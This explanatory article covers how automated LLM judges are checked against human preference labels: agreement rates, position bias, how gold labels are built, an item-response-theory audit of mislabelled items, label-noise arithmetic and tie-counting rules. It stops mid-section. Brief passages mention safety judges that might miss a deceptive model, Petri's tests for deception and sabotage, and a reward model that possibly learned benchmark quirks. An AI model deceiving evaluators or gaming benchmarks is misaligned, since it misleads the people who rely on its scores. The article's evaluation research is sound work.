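# Checking automated LLM judges against human preference labels

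## What does it mean to check an automated judge against human preferences?

An automated judge is a large language model that grades the outputs of other language models, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers either prompt an ordinary model to do this or train one specially. They give the judge a task with one or more responses and record its verdict. Because the judge can be wrong, developers compare a sample of its verdicts with human verdicts on the same responses and report the percentage that match. This percentage, called the agreement rate, is the usual evidence that a judge can be trusted.

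### What a judge does

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three ways to use an LLM as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and scores it. In reference-guided grading, it also has a worked solution to compare with the answer.

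The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, from 45 pairs for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring each answer separately avoids that problem, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and the scores are likely to shift more when the judge model changes. A reference solution helps when a wrong answer would otherwise mislead the judge. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved the problem itself and used that solution as a reference for grading, it failed in 3.

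All three forms are in use today, sometimes within the same index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the nine tests behind the company's index of model ability. In AA-Briefcase, judges compare two finished pieces of business work. In GDP.pdf, a judge grades answers about long professional documents criterion by criterion. In HLE-Diamond, a model checks whether an answer is equivalent to the reference answer.

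The standard check comes from pairwise comparison and uses preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two responses. A rater picks the better response or calls a tie. The same reasoning applies, with small changes, to pass/fail verdicts and category labels.

Developers use automated judges mainly to save time and money. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare work by AI models with work by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model. The team also released an automated grader that is much faster and cheaper, though they do not consider it a full substitute for the experts. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that a judge can also explain every verdict at almost no extra cost.

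### What depends on the verdicts

Automated judges are most visible in model comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* takes the GDPval tasks and replaces the professionals with a panel of judge models. The wins and losses determine each model's Elo rating, a system also used in chess. The top three models are Claude Opus 5.5 with 1866 points, Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. These gaps are so small that a slight bias in the judges toward one developer's style could change the order.

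In training, a judge's errors can do more lasting damage. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs so that it produces more of them. Where a program can test the output, as with most code, the reward is easy to compute. For everything else, developers traditionally collected many human preferences and trained a separate scoring model on them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open models, instead describes using the model in training to judge outputs with the help of rubrics, so that it improves at producing and judging them together. The developers report that they needed only a minimal set of human annotations. If such a judge consistently misses a type of error, the model can learn to make that error.

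A judge's accuracy matters even more in safety evaluations, where a judge that overlooks deception makes a deceptive model look safe. Anthropic built Petri, an open-source set of tests in which an "auditor" model tests another model in simulated scenarios and a separate judge scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 has gone through these tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research.

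### The check, on ten pairs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a judge can replace human raters. The developer collects ten prompts and obtains two responses to each, A and B. A person reads all ten pairs and picks the better response in each, with no ties. These picks are the gold labels, which the developer treats as correct when scoring the judge, though some may be wrong. The ten pairs and their labels form a gold set.

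Next the judge sees each of the same pairs twice, once with A first and once with B first. This position swap is needed because some judges respond to the order as well as the content. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect by having one model answer each question twice, so that the two answers were very similar. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. All three judges are long out of date, but the precaution is still used. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained a judge on human preference data and switched the two responses in each training example to keep it from learning to favour one position.

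The developer in the example might get these results:

| Pair | Gold label | Judge, A shown first | Judge, B shown first | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | yes |
| 2 | B | B | B | yes |
| 3 | A | A | A | yes |
| 4 | A | A | B | no |
| 5 | B | B | B | yes |
| 6 | B | A | A | no |
| 7 | A | A | A | yes |
| 8 | B | B | B | yes |
| 9 | A | A | A | yes |
| 10 | B | B | B | yes |

If a judge's preference matches the human label on eight of ten pairs, the agreement rate is 80%. Random guessing between the two answers would average 50%, so the useful part of the scale runs from 50% to 100%.

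The developer needs a rule for scoring pair 4, because the judge chose whichever response came first. Zheng and colleagues call such a result a tie. *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains judges to be more consistent, uses a stricter rule and counts a pair as correctly judged only if the verdict holds in both orders. When the gold labels contain no ties, both rules count pair 4 as a miss. If the developer had skipped the swap and always shown A first, pair 4 would have counted as a match and the judge would have scored 90%.

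Pair 6 is a different sort of miss, because the judge chose A both times and the person chose B. The judge may have overlooked an error in A, or the person may have overlooked one in B. The two responses may also have been about equally good, and the person happened to like B. The count records the same miss in each case.

A common way to put the 80% in context is to have a second person label the same ten pairs. If the two people pick the same response on eight of them, human–human agreement is also 80%, and the judge matches the first person as often as another human does. With many raters, Zheng and colleagues generalise the count to the probability that a random rater of one kind and a random rater of the other agree on a random question.

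### Reliability and validity

Pairs 4 and 6 illustrate two distinct properties of a measurement, reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid, because someone who weighs 70 kilos sees 72 every time. Weighing themselves again won't expose the fault, and neither will using a second scale from the same faulty batch.

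An automated judge can be valid for one purpose and not for another, because whether an error matters depends on how the scores are used. A scale that reads two kilos too high gives the wrong weight but still shows which of two people is heavier, because the error is the same for both. Similarly, a judge that scores every response one point too high would still rank pairs correctly. But a judge that adds a point only to the longer response would rank some pairs wrongly.

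A developer can test a judge's reliability without hiring anyone, by rerunning the judge, swapping the positions of the answers or bringing in a second model. Because these tests are cheap, developers may be tempted to run no others. Reliability can also be improved separately from accuracy. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency across the two orders from 65% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples to the prompt, but warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

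In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges from different developers and three human annotators rated model-written legal reasoning on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the LLM judges agreed with one another at 0.41, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, and the humans at only 0.09. Each LLM judge's scores correlated weakly with the average of the human scores, at between 0.16 and 0.33. The paper concludes that the LLM judges share a pattern of their own instead of tracking human judgment. That may be so, but the humans agreed so little that their average is an unreliable reference, and even an excellent judge would have trouble correlating with it.

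Human labels also need to be checked for reliability. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) checked both an LLM judge and human labels. They used the judge to classify 32,340 chatbot replies to users who had disputed an answer, far too many to label by hand. One expert labelled 320 of the replies, about 1%, to test the judge, and a second expert labelled 100 of those to test whether people could apply the categories consistently. The judge agreed with the first expert on 82.2% of labels, while the two experts agreed with each other on 77.5%.

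The judge scored higher than a trained human, but the two percentages come from samples of different sizes, and both are averages over four separate questions about each reply. One question was whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. When both experts agreed on the answer to this question, the judge gave the same answer only 44.9% of the time. On each of the other three questions, it matched the experts' shared answer in at least 84% of such cases. When the researchers merged the four options into two, roughly "kept" and "dropped", agreement rose from 44.9% to 85.2%. The judge was therefore usable for the coarse distinction but poor at the fine one, a difference that the 82.2% average does not show.

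### Where the practice comes from

Machine translation researchers were checking automatic graders against people long before chatbots. BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, and ROUGE, a 2004 counterpart for summaries, score a text by its similarity to a reference text. Such a score is useful only if it rises and falls with human opinion. The Workshop on Machine Translation has run a shared task to test this for more than ten years, as Deutsch, Foster and Freitag explain in *Ties Matter* (2023). The organisers collect metric scores and human scores for the same translations and calculate how well the two agree or correlate, a process researchers call meta-evaluation.

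From 2020 the workshop took its human scores from expert translators, whose ratings are more reliable than the crowdsourced ones it had used before. It also changed the statistic for measuring agreement with human scores several times. By 2023 the metrics under test included GEMBA, which prompts GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a quality score and is therefore an LLM judge, although it is called a metric.

Similarity to a reference works badly for open-ended questions, where two excellent answers may share hardly a phrase. Several groups turned to language models at about the same time. The 2023 work listed in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) includes G-Eval, which gave GPT-4 explicit criteria for grading generated text, and AlpacaFarm, which simulated human preference data. Zheng and colleagues said a systematic comparison with people was still missing, and they carried one out. They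 compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 votes from the public, and reported agreement above 80%, about the same as the agreement between humans.

That result made the practice respectable, and later work has reused its numbers in other settings. *MindTailor* (2026), a system for emotional support, still uses the human–human agreement measured in 2023 as the reference point for its own judges. But those raters were mostly graduate students comparing chatbot answers on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics. People comparing replies to someone in distress may well agree at a different rate.

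Agreement rates between automated judges and people vary widely in recent work. The automated grader of Patwardhan and colleagues matched experts 66% of the time, while experts matched one another 71% of the time. The corresponding figures were 86.7% and 88.9% for *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour, and 96.2% and 99.8% for *MKA* (2026), which grades professional tasks against pass/fail criteria. The tasks, people and kinds of verdict differed, so the judge with the highest agreement rate is not necessarily the best. For the same reason, a developer's report that a judge matches people on 85% of preference pairs does not by itself show how good the judge is.

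## Where do gold labels come from, and how often are they wrong?

Few published gold sets were labeled like the ten-pair example above, where one person read every pair and picked a winner. Some sets record people's votes. In others, the developers based the label on how they produced the two responses or on which answer is correct. An agreement rate of 85% therefore means different things on different sets, and on several of the best-known ones it doesn't measure agreement with human preferences.

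### Labels from human votes

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, and collected answers from six models. Their 58 labellers, mostly students from more than ten universities, earned $20 for judging 20 questions. The labellers compared answers from two unnamed models and could look at a reference solution for some of the mathematics and reasoning questions. They could skip up to five questions and were asked to call ties sparingly. The labellers cast about 3,000 votes.

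Chatbot Arena, from the same team, collects more votes but has less control over who votes and what they ask. Visitors to a public website put the same question to two anonymous models, vote for the better answer and only then learn which models they were. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month, without paying voters or requiring them to register. Visitors choose their own questions, so the set is closer to real use, but nobody knows much about the voters. Each conversation also belongs to a single visitor, so a pair of answers normally gets only one human verdict, and the judge's agreement with humans can't be compared with humans' agreement with each other.

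*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a larger collection, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), for testing reward models, whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. It has 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses in two parts, only one of which contains human preferences.

Other datasets collect human judgments in different forms. MultiPref has verdicts from both crowdworkers and experts. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, annotators rate each response on attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, so users have to infer preferences from the ratings. HelpSteer2-Preference has direct preferences on the same material. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that this companion set leaves out pairs that annotators could not tell apart.

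### Labels without a vote

Many developers get their labels in other ways because votes are expensive and partly a matter of taste. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes how each of several popular sets got its labels.

LLMBar pairs a response that follows an instruction with one that departs from it. The response that follows the instruction is labeled better, however polished the other one looks, so that the label doesn't depend on taste. The adversarial part keeps only pairs that ChatGPT misjudged. In one subset, the worse response is a sensible answer to a slightly different instruction.

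*RewardBench* (2024) mixes several kinds of label. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. For reasoning, the chosen response is working code or a correct solution, and the rejected one contains a bug or an error. For safety, the chosen response is usually the one that refuses a dangerous request or answers a harmless one.

The chat labels are less direct. For many of them, the developers took two models with very different win rates on AlpacaEval, an existing chatbot benchmark, and labelled the stronger model's response as better. For some of the harder chat pairs, they used scores from GPT-4 as a judge, pairing a chosen response that scored 7 or 8 out of 10 with a rejected one that scored 5 or 6. People checked these labels by hand, but a new judge's agreement rate on the harder pairs still partly measures how often it agrees with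 GPT-4.

For the successor set, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, gathered new prompts from people instead of reusing old test questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) counts 1,865 cases. Apart from a subset on ties, each has one chosen response and three rejected ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The labelling rule changes from subset to subset:

- On factuality, two LLM judges mark answers as accurate or inaccurate, and an item stays in the set only if they agree.
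- On precise instructions, a program tests whether each response meets a constraint, such as using a given word in the fifteenth sentence.
- On mathematics, majority voting separates correct from incorrect answers, and people verify every item.
- On safety, GPT-4o applies written criteria, and people verify about half of the results.
- On focus, a language model rewrites the prompt so that it draws off-topic answers, which become the rejected ones.

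RM-Bench tests whether a judge prefers style to substance. Each correct response and each flawed one comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The hardest pairs match a concise correct response with a detailed, formatted, flawed one. In the chat part, GPT-4o wrote the correct response, and the developers inserted factual errors into it to make the flawed one. In the code and mathematics parts, the label depends on unit tests or a known answer.

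JudgeBench contains only correctness labels. Its developers took difficult questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. A program compared each final answer with the answer key, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the result. The other part of PPE also labels responses by correctness. *S2J* (2025) lists tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming among that part's sources, including MMLU-Pro, MATH and MBPP Plus.

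The labels in JudgeBench, RM-Bench, LLMBar, RewardBench 2, the correctness part of PPE and most of RewardBench are not human preferences. People verified many of these labels, but they checked whether an answer was correct or on topic, not which answer they preferred. That is fine if a developer wants to know whether a judge can spot a wrong answer, and JudgeBench is better suited to that than human votes are. But a high score on these sets is not evidence that the judge shares people's preferences.

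### What a set loses by keeping only clear cases

Developers often improve their labels by discarding ambiguous or disputed items. HelpSteer2-Preference drops indistinguishable pairs, and the factuality part of RewardBench 2 drops items on which two LLM judges disagree. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant ignores a user's stored preferences when they are inappropriate, such as a taste for emojis when writing to a tax official. It likewise keeps only cases with a clear answer and excludes those where judgments might vary between cultures or social settings.

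Land and Bikel note that pairs of nearly equal responses can be useful in training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test items, because judges are scored as if every label were correct. A judge should not lose a point for disagreeing with the label on two equally good slogans.

Removing the pairs that annotators disagree on leaves an easier test set. When Zheng and colleagues compared results across pairs of models, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% where the two models had similar win rates to nearly 100% where one was far better. Suppose annotators agree on 700 of 1,000 pairs, and a judge matches the label on 95% of those but on only 60% of the other 300. Its agreement rate is 84.5% on the full set and 95% on the filtered one. If a developer then uses the judge to compare two models of nearly equal quality, most of the pairs will resemble the 300 that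 the filter removed.

Filtering also makes human–human agreement useless as a baseline. On a set that keeps only unanimous pairs, that agreement is 100% by construction, and nobody can tell how often people would have disagreed on the original material. If language models do the filtering, the set also loses pairs that confuse them, which are among the most informative for testing an LLM judge.

### Finding wrong labels with item response theory

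Rereading a large gold set by hand takes a lot of expert time, so errors tend to go uncorrected. Land and Bikel, of the company Writer, devised a method for finding the most likely errors automatically. They ran 114 models from 2023 to 2026, including six reward models, on seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Four were gold sets for judges: RewardBench, RewardBench 2 (which Land helped develop), RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three were multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and versions of the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH.

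Item response theory comes from the study of exams. It uses a table of who got which question right to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If the best students keep missing a question that weaker students get "right", the answer key is probably wrong. When the method is used to check gold labels, the students are language models, and a "right" answer is one that matches the label.

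The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Land and Bikel first removed items that could not help: 137 with a tied or invalid leading answer, and 1,685 on which every ordinary language model gave the same answer. That left 19,164 items. They then estimated each model's ability using only the items on which models with better overall scores also did better, so that bad labels would not distort the scale.

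Next they fitted a curve to each item, giving the probability that a model matches the label:

P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(k(θ − b))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. k sets how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the label with probability c, and an arbitrarily strong one with probability d. If the label is right, d should be close to 1 even for a hard item, because a strong enough model will answer it correctly.

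To find suspect labels, Land and Bikel fitted every item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. With d at 0, the formula reduces to c × (1 − σ(k(θ − b))), which falls towards zero as ability increases. They flagged an item if this curve fitted the models' answers better than the curve with d at 1, which rises towards 1. For example, if the weakest third of the models match a label 55% of the time, the middle third 40% and the strongest third 10%, the falling curve fits better and the item is flagged. A difficult item with a correct label might instead produce 45%, 50% and 75%, and would not be flagged.

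The method flagged 874 items, which the benchmarks share very unevenly:

| Benchmark | Items | Items in the fit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,652 | 2,126 | 86 (4.0%) |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,385 | 1,373 | 139 (10.1%) |
| RM-Bench | 10,324 | 9,102 | 596 (6.5%) |
| JudgeBench | 249 | 241 | 21 (8.7%) |
| Three multiple-choice tests | 6,376 | 6,322 | 32 (0.5%) |

RM-Bench accounts for two thirds of the flags, partly because it repeats each pair in several styles, so one faulty label can appear many times. Flag rates also vary widely within the sets. In the hard chat pairings of RM-Bench, 32% of the items are flagged, compared with less than 1% in the reasoning part of RewardBench.

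Land and Bikel checked the flags against a separate verdict that classed each item as mislabelled, correct or subjective. Excluding subjective items, 98% of the 100 most strongly flagged items were mislabelled, as were 95% of the top 200. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

More than 18,000 items have no flag, so that 3% amounts to about 550 doubtful labels. The flagged items add roughly 700 more, bringing the total to between 6% and 7% of the items in the fit. The share is probably higher in the gold sets for judges, since the multiple-choice tests have very few flags.

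Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models reject the label is much simpler and works almost as well. Its precision in the top 200 is 91.5%, so a developer can find many of the worst labels without fitting any curves. Land and Bikel also read the 27 items where every ordinary language model disagreed with the label, and judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 subjective.

### How the labels go wrong

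Wrong labels most often come from the rule that produced them. In one RM-Bench item, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen response is one sentence that restates the task, and the rejected one is a working program. The developers had shortened the correct response so much that nothing useful remained. GPT-4's scores cause a similar problem in the chat part of RewardBench. In an item about business etiquette in Japan, the chosen response claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, which is close to the reverse of the truth. It was longer than the accurate response, and GPT-4 had scored it higher.

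Other errors come from older datasets. In one GSM8K question, two people each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The total is 240, but the key gives 150, and the multiple-choice version doesn't include 240 as an option. JudgeBench took a wrong key from MMLU-Pro for a question about the path of an object that a hawk drops. The original textbook answer was 209.1 metres, but the key became 198.7 when the problem was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro. Both responses in the JudgeBench pair are wrong, but a judge gets a point for preferring the one that matches the faulty key.

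The remaining doubtful items have no single best answer. One pair contains two slogans for an environmental charity, one plain and one poetic. Another contains two programs with identical code and slightly different surrounding text. These items tend to have weaker flags, which explains much of the fall in precision further down the ranking.

### How far to trust the audit

The precision figures are weakened by their reliance on verdicts that also came from a language model. GPT-5.4 read each item and arguments from up to three strong models that agreed with the label and up to three that did not, then decided which side was right. Both the flags and the verdicts therefore depend on the outputs of strong models. If those models share an error, they will reject a correct label, and GPT-5.4 may well reject it too.

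Land and Bikel tested part of this concern by removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models, which left the ranking almost unchanged. GPT-5.4's own answers therefore did not cause the flags, but the other 113 models could still share its errors. They also read every strongly flagged item outside GPQA and found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors but sometimes defended a label they would have called subjective. In one case it seems to have relied on other models' miscounts of palindromes.

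GPQA Diamond provides a more independent test. Experts wrote its questions, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly before it could enter the set, so Land and Bikel treated all its labels as correct. Their method still flagged 6 of the 165 items, or 3.6%, which is not far below the 4.6% for all benchmarks together. On these six questions, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong answer, so accuracy fell as models got stronger, just as it does when a label is wrong. Only one of the six was among the top 200 flags, so the strongest flags remain good evidence of a bad label. A weak flag on a hard question is only a reason to look again, and Land and Bikel describe the flagged items as a queue for review.

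An earlier human check seems to suggest the opposite. Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 small reward models, the largest with about 10 billion parameters, and relied heavily on RewardBench to compare them. To check its labels, they sampled 50 of the items that their ten best models most often got wrong. Three senior doctoral students in natural language processing labelled each item, and their majority verdict matched the existing label on 49 of the 50 (98%).

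This test is less severe than it would be if bad labels caused most of the models' mistakes. The models were weak by today's standards. The best scored about 88% on RewardBench and most of the others scored well below that, so they missed far more items than the set has bad labels. Many of the items they missed most often were probably designed to mislead, such as the LLMBar pairs, where the label is right but a weak judge prefers the other response for its polish. The audit used much stronger models, whose disagreements with the label are more often due to label errors.

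The two results are also closer than they look. RewardBench has the smallest share of flags among the four gold sets, at 4%. If 4% of its labels were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain at most one bad label about 40% of the time. If 10% were wrong, that would still happen about 3% of the time. The 98% is therefore consistent with an error rate of a few per cent, but it is not evidence about RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench, which have more flags.

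The reviewers in the two studies also differed in which errors they could notice. One of the labels that Land and Bikel rejected favours an answer about dyeing with lichen that sounds expert but attributes the colour to betalains, pigments that lichens do not contain. Three computer scientists could easily miss that error, and their majority vote would then confirm the label. The results of the human vote also had no separate category for "subjective" items, whereas the audit counted them as doubtful. Together, the two studies suggest that RewardBench is mostly sound, with an error rate of perhaps 3–5%, and that the newer and harder sets have higher error rates.

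### What label errors do to an agreement rate

The effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate when the judge chooses between two responses and each pair has a right answer. Let a be the judge's true accuracy, the share of pairs on which it picks the better response, and e the share of labels that are wrong. Assume for now that the judge is no more likely to err on a mislabelled pair than on any other.

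The judge matches the label in two situations. Either both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − e), or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)e. With only two responses to choose from, two wrong verdicts are always the same verdict. Adding the two gives:

observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

For a judge with 95% accuracy and labels with 5% errors, this is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The judge is wrong on one pair in twenty but appears to be wrong on almost two. The table shows the same calculation for other values:

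| True accuracy | No label errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

If a fraction e of the gold labels are wrong, even a perfect judge should be expected to agree with only 1 − e of them, or 90% when e is 10%. Label errors also shrink the gap between two judges to 1 − 2e of its true size, so at the same error rate a true gap of ten points is measured as eight. A developer who knows e can calculate a judge's true accuracy, a, as a = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − 2e). For example, 85% agreement on labels with 5% errors corresponds to a true accuracy of about 89%.

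Independent errors in the labels are therefore fairly harmless. They lower the score of any judge that is better than chance, but on average they don't change which of two judges ranks higher. Errors in the labels are a bigger problem when the judge makes the same ones.

Let s be the share of pairs on which both are wrong. The share on which both are right is then a − e + s, and adding the pairs on which both are wrong gives:

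observed agreement = a − e + 2s

If a is 0.95 and e is 0.05, independent errors give s = 0.0025 and the same 90.5% agreement as before. Agreement rises to 100% if the judge errs on exactly the pairs with wrong labels (s = 0.05), and falls to 90% if it never errs on a pair with a wrong label (s = 0). A judge with a true accuracy of 95% can therefore score anywhere from 90% to 100%.

Shared errors can also make a worse judge score higher than a better one. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong because the labellers are too easily impressed by long, formatted answers. A judge with exactly the same weakness has a true accuracy of 90% but an agreement rate of 100%. A judge with 97% accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to the labellers', has an agreement rate of 87.6%.

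At least one real judge has results like this. Land and Bikel checked how often each reward model agreed with the labels that their method had strongly flagged as wrong. Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B did so 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Its developers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025), had collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them. They reported that their best model beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks, including all four gold sets in the audit.

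The training data may have included some of the test items, or material made in the same way. The developers may also have tuned the model towards these benchmarks until it learned their quirks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data for this version is not public, and they call the result a warning sign, not proof. The effect on the score is probably modest. On RewardBench 2, 63 of the 1,373 items in the fit have a strong flag. If the 40-point difference held there, it would add about two points to the score, enough to matter near the top of a leaderboard but not to explain a large lead.

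A judge can share errors with the gold labels even when no test data has leaked. If GPT-4 or a pair of LLM judges decided the labels, a similar model will tend to repeat their mistakes. Human labels can also drift towards a judge's. In the MT-Bench study, labellers who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Labellers who agreed with GPT-4 were not asked to reconsider, so such changes can only raise agreement. If labellers switched on a third of their disagreements, an agreement rate of 85% would become 90%, whether or not GPT-4 was right.

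Neither the audit nor the check by three annotators would catch many errors of this sort, because both looked for bad labels where models and labels disagree. If strong models agree with a wrong label, the item looks like an easy one with a correct label. To find such errors, a developer needs people to relabel a random sample of all pairs, including those on which the judge and the gold label agree, without seeing either verdict.

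## How should ties be counted?

In the ten-pair example, the person always picked a winner. People can also call a tie in many gold sets, and so can most judges, so developers need a rule for pairs that only the person or only the judge calls a tie. The choice of rule can shift a judge's agreement rate by more than 20 points and can change which of two judges scores higher.

### What a tie can mean

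A person who calls a tie may think both answers are good or both are bad. They may also be unable to tell which answer is better, for example because the answers are proofs they can't follow. Many developers also record a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changes an LLM judge's verdict.

Search Arena, a website where visitors compare models that search the web, has separate options for two good answers and two bad ones. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,103 Search Arena comparisons. Visitors chose an ordinary tie in 20.5% of them and marked both answers as bad in another 11.4%. Neither verdict helps a developer decide which model is better, but a single tie option would hide how often both answers were bad.

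How often people call ties also depends on their instructions. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues asked people to call ties sparingly, which probably turned some ties into wins. Many other sets have no tie option. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) proved that such forced choices can't reveal how many pairs are really ties. If people who have to choose pick A 60% of the time and B 40%, the true split could be 60% for A, 40% for B and no ties, or it could be 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% ties.

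When annotators must pick a winner for every pair, the gold set records a preference even where the answers are tied. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, give an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used set of training data. Two answers describe the dancer Ninette de Valois in almost the same words, and GPT-4 scored both at 8.5, yet the data lists one as preferred. A judge can match such a label only by luck. If 30 of 100 pairs were really tied and annotators picked winners for them at random, a judge that was right about the other 70 would match only about 85 labels.

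Flipped verdicts are harder to interpret, because a flip may come from the judge's position bias more than from the answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B. In their model, swapping the answers reverses the effect of position and leaves the judge's preference alone:

log-odds with A first = preference + position bias

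log-odds with B first = preference − position bias

The average of the two values is therefore the preference, and half their difference is the bias. Suppose a judge picks A 88% of the time when A comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are about +2 and −1, which gives a preference of 0.5 towards A and a position bias of 1.5. Without the bias, this judge would pick A about 62% of the time, but the usual rule records a tie. In this model the favoured answer changes with the order whenever the bias is larger than the preference, so a heavily biased judge will produce "ties" even on pairs where it has a real preference. Most judges return only a verdict, without probabilities, so a developer needs many swapped pairs to estimate the bias.

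For a judge with a moderate bias, a verdict that flips when the order of the answers is swapped is a reasonable sign that the two answers are close. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, but for only 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which is closer to it in quality.

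### GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues reported agreement on MT-Bench under two rules. These are the 2023 results for the first question of each conversation:

| | Counting ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and humans | 66% of 1,343 votes | 85% of 859 votes |
| Humans and other humans | 63% of 721 votes | 81% of 479 votes |

In the "counting ties" column, two verdicts match if both sides picked the same answer or both called a tie. A flipped verdict from GPT-4 counts as a tie. Random guessing would give 33% agreement in this column. The other column includes only cases where both sides picked a winner, so random guessing would give 50%.

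The agreement of more than 80% that made LLM judges credible comes from the column without ties, which leaves out 484 of the 1,343 votes for GPT-4 and humans (36%) and 242 of the 721 for pairs of humans (34%). Agreement on the omitted votes was much lower. Based on the reported percentages, GPT-4 and humans matched on about 886 votes in the full set and 730 in the reduced one, so they matched on only about 156 of the 484 omitted votes. In the other two thirds, one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. Pairs of humans did no better, agreeing a little over a quarter of the time when at least one of them called a tie.

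On the first question, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other, whether or not ties were counted. On the follow-up question, GPT-4's agreement with people was higher than people's agreement with each other when ties were excluded (85% to 82%), but slightly lower when they were included (66% to 67%).

The rule makes a bigger difference when developers compare several judges. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the results were:

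| Judge | Agreement with humans, counting ties | Agreement without ties | Share of votes kept without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

GPT-4 agrees with human votes more often than GPT-3.5 and Claude do, by at least 10 points if ties count but by only 3 or 4 if they don't. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to position bias. GPT-3.5 and Claude changed their verdicts more often when the order of the answers was swapped. Each changed verdict was recorded as a tie, so excluding ties removed that pair from the calculation. Claude's 84% agreement without ties covers less than half of the votes, which a developer who saw only that figure would not know.

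### Two judges under four rules

A made-up example makes it easier to see how much depends on the rule. A gold set has 100 pairs, of which 35 have the label A, 35 have the label B and 30 are ties. Judge 1 never calls a tie, and Judge 2 calls one when in doubt. Their verdicts are:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label has a winner, judge picks it | 60 | 48 |
| Label has a winner, judge picks the other answer | 10 | 6 |
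| Label has a winner, judge calls a tie | 0 | 16 |
| Label is a tie, judge calls a tie | 0 | 18 |
| Label is a tie, judge picks a winner | 30 | 12 |

A developer could score these verdicts in at least four ways:

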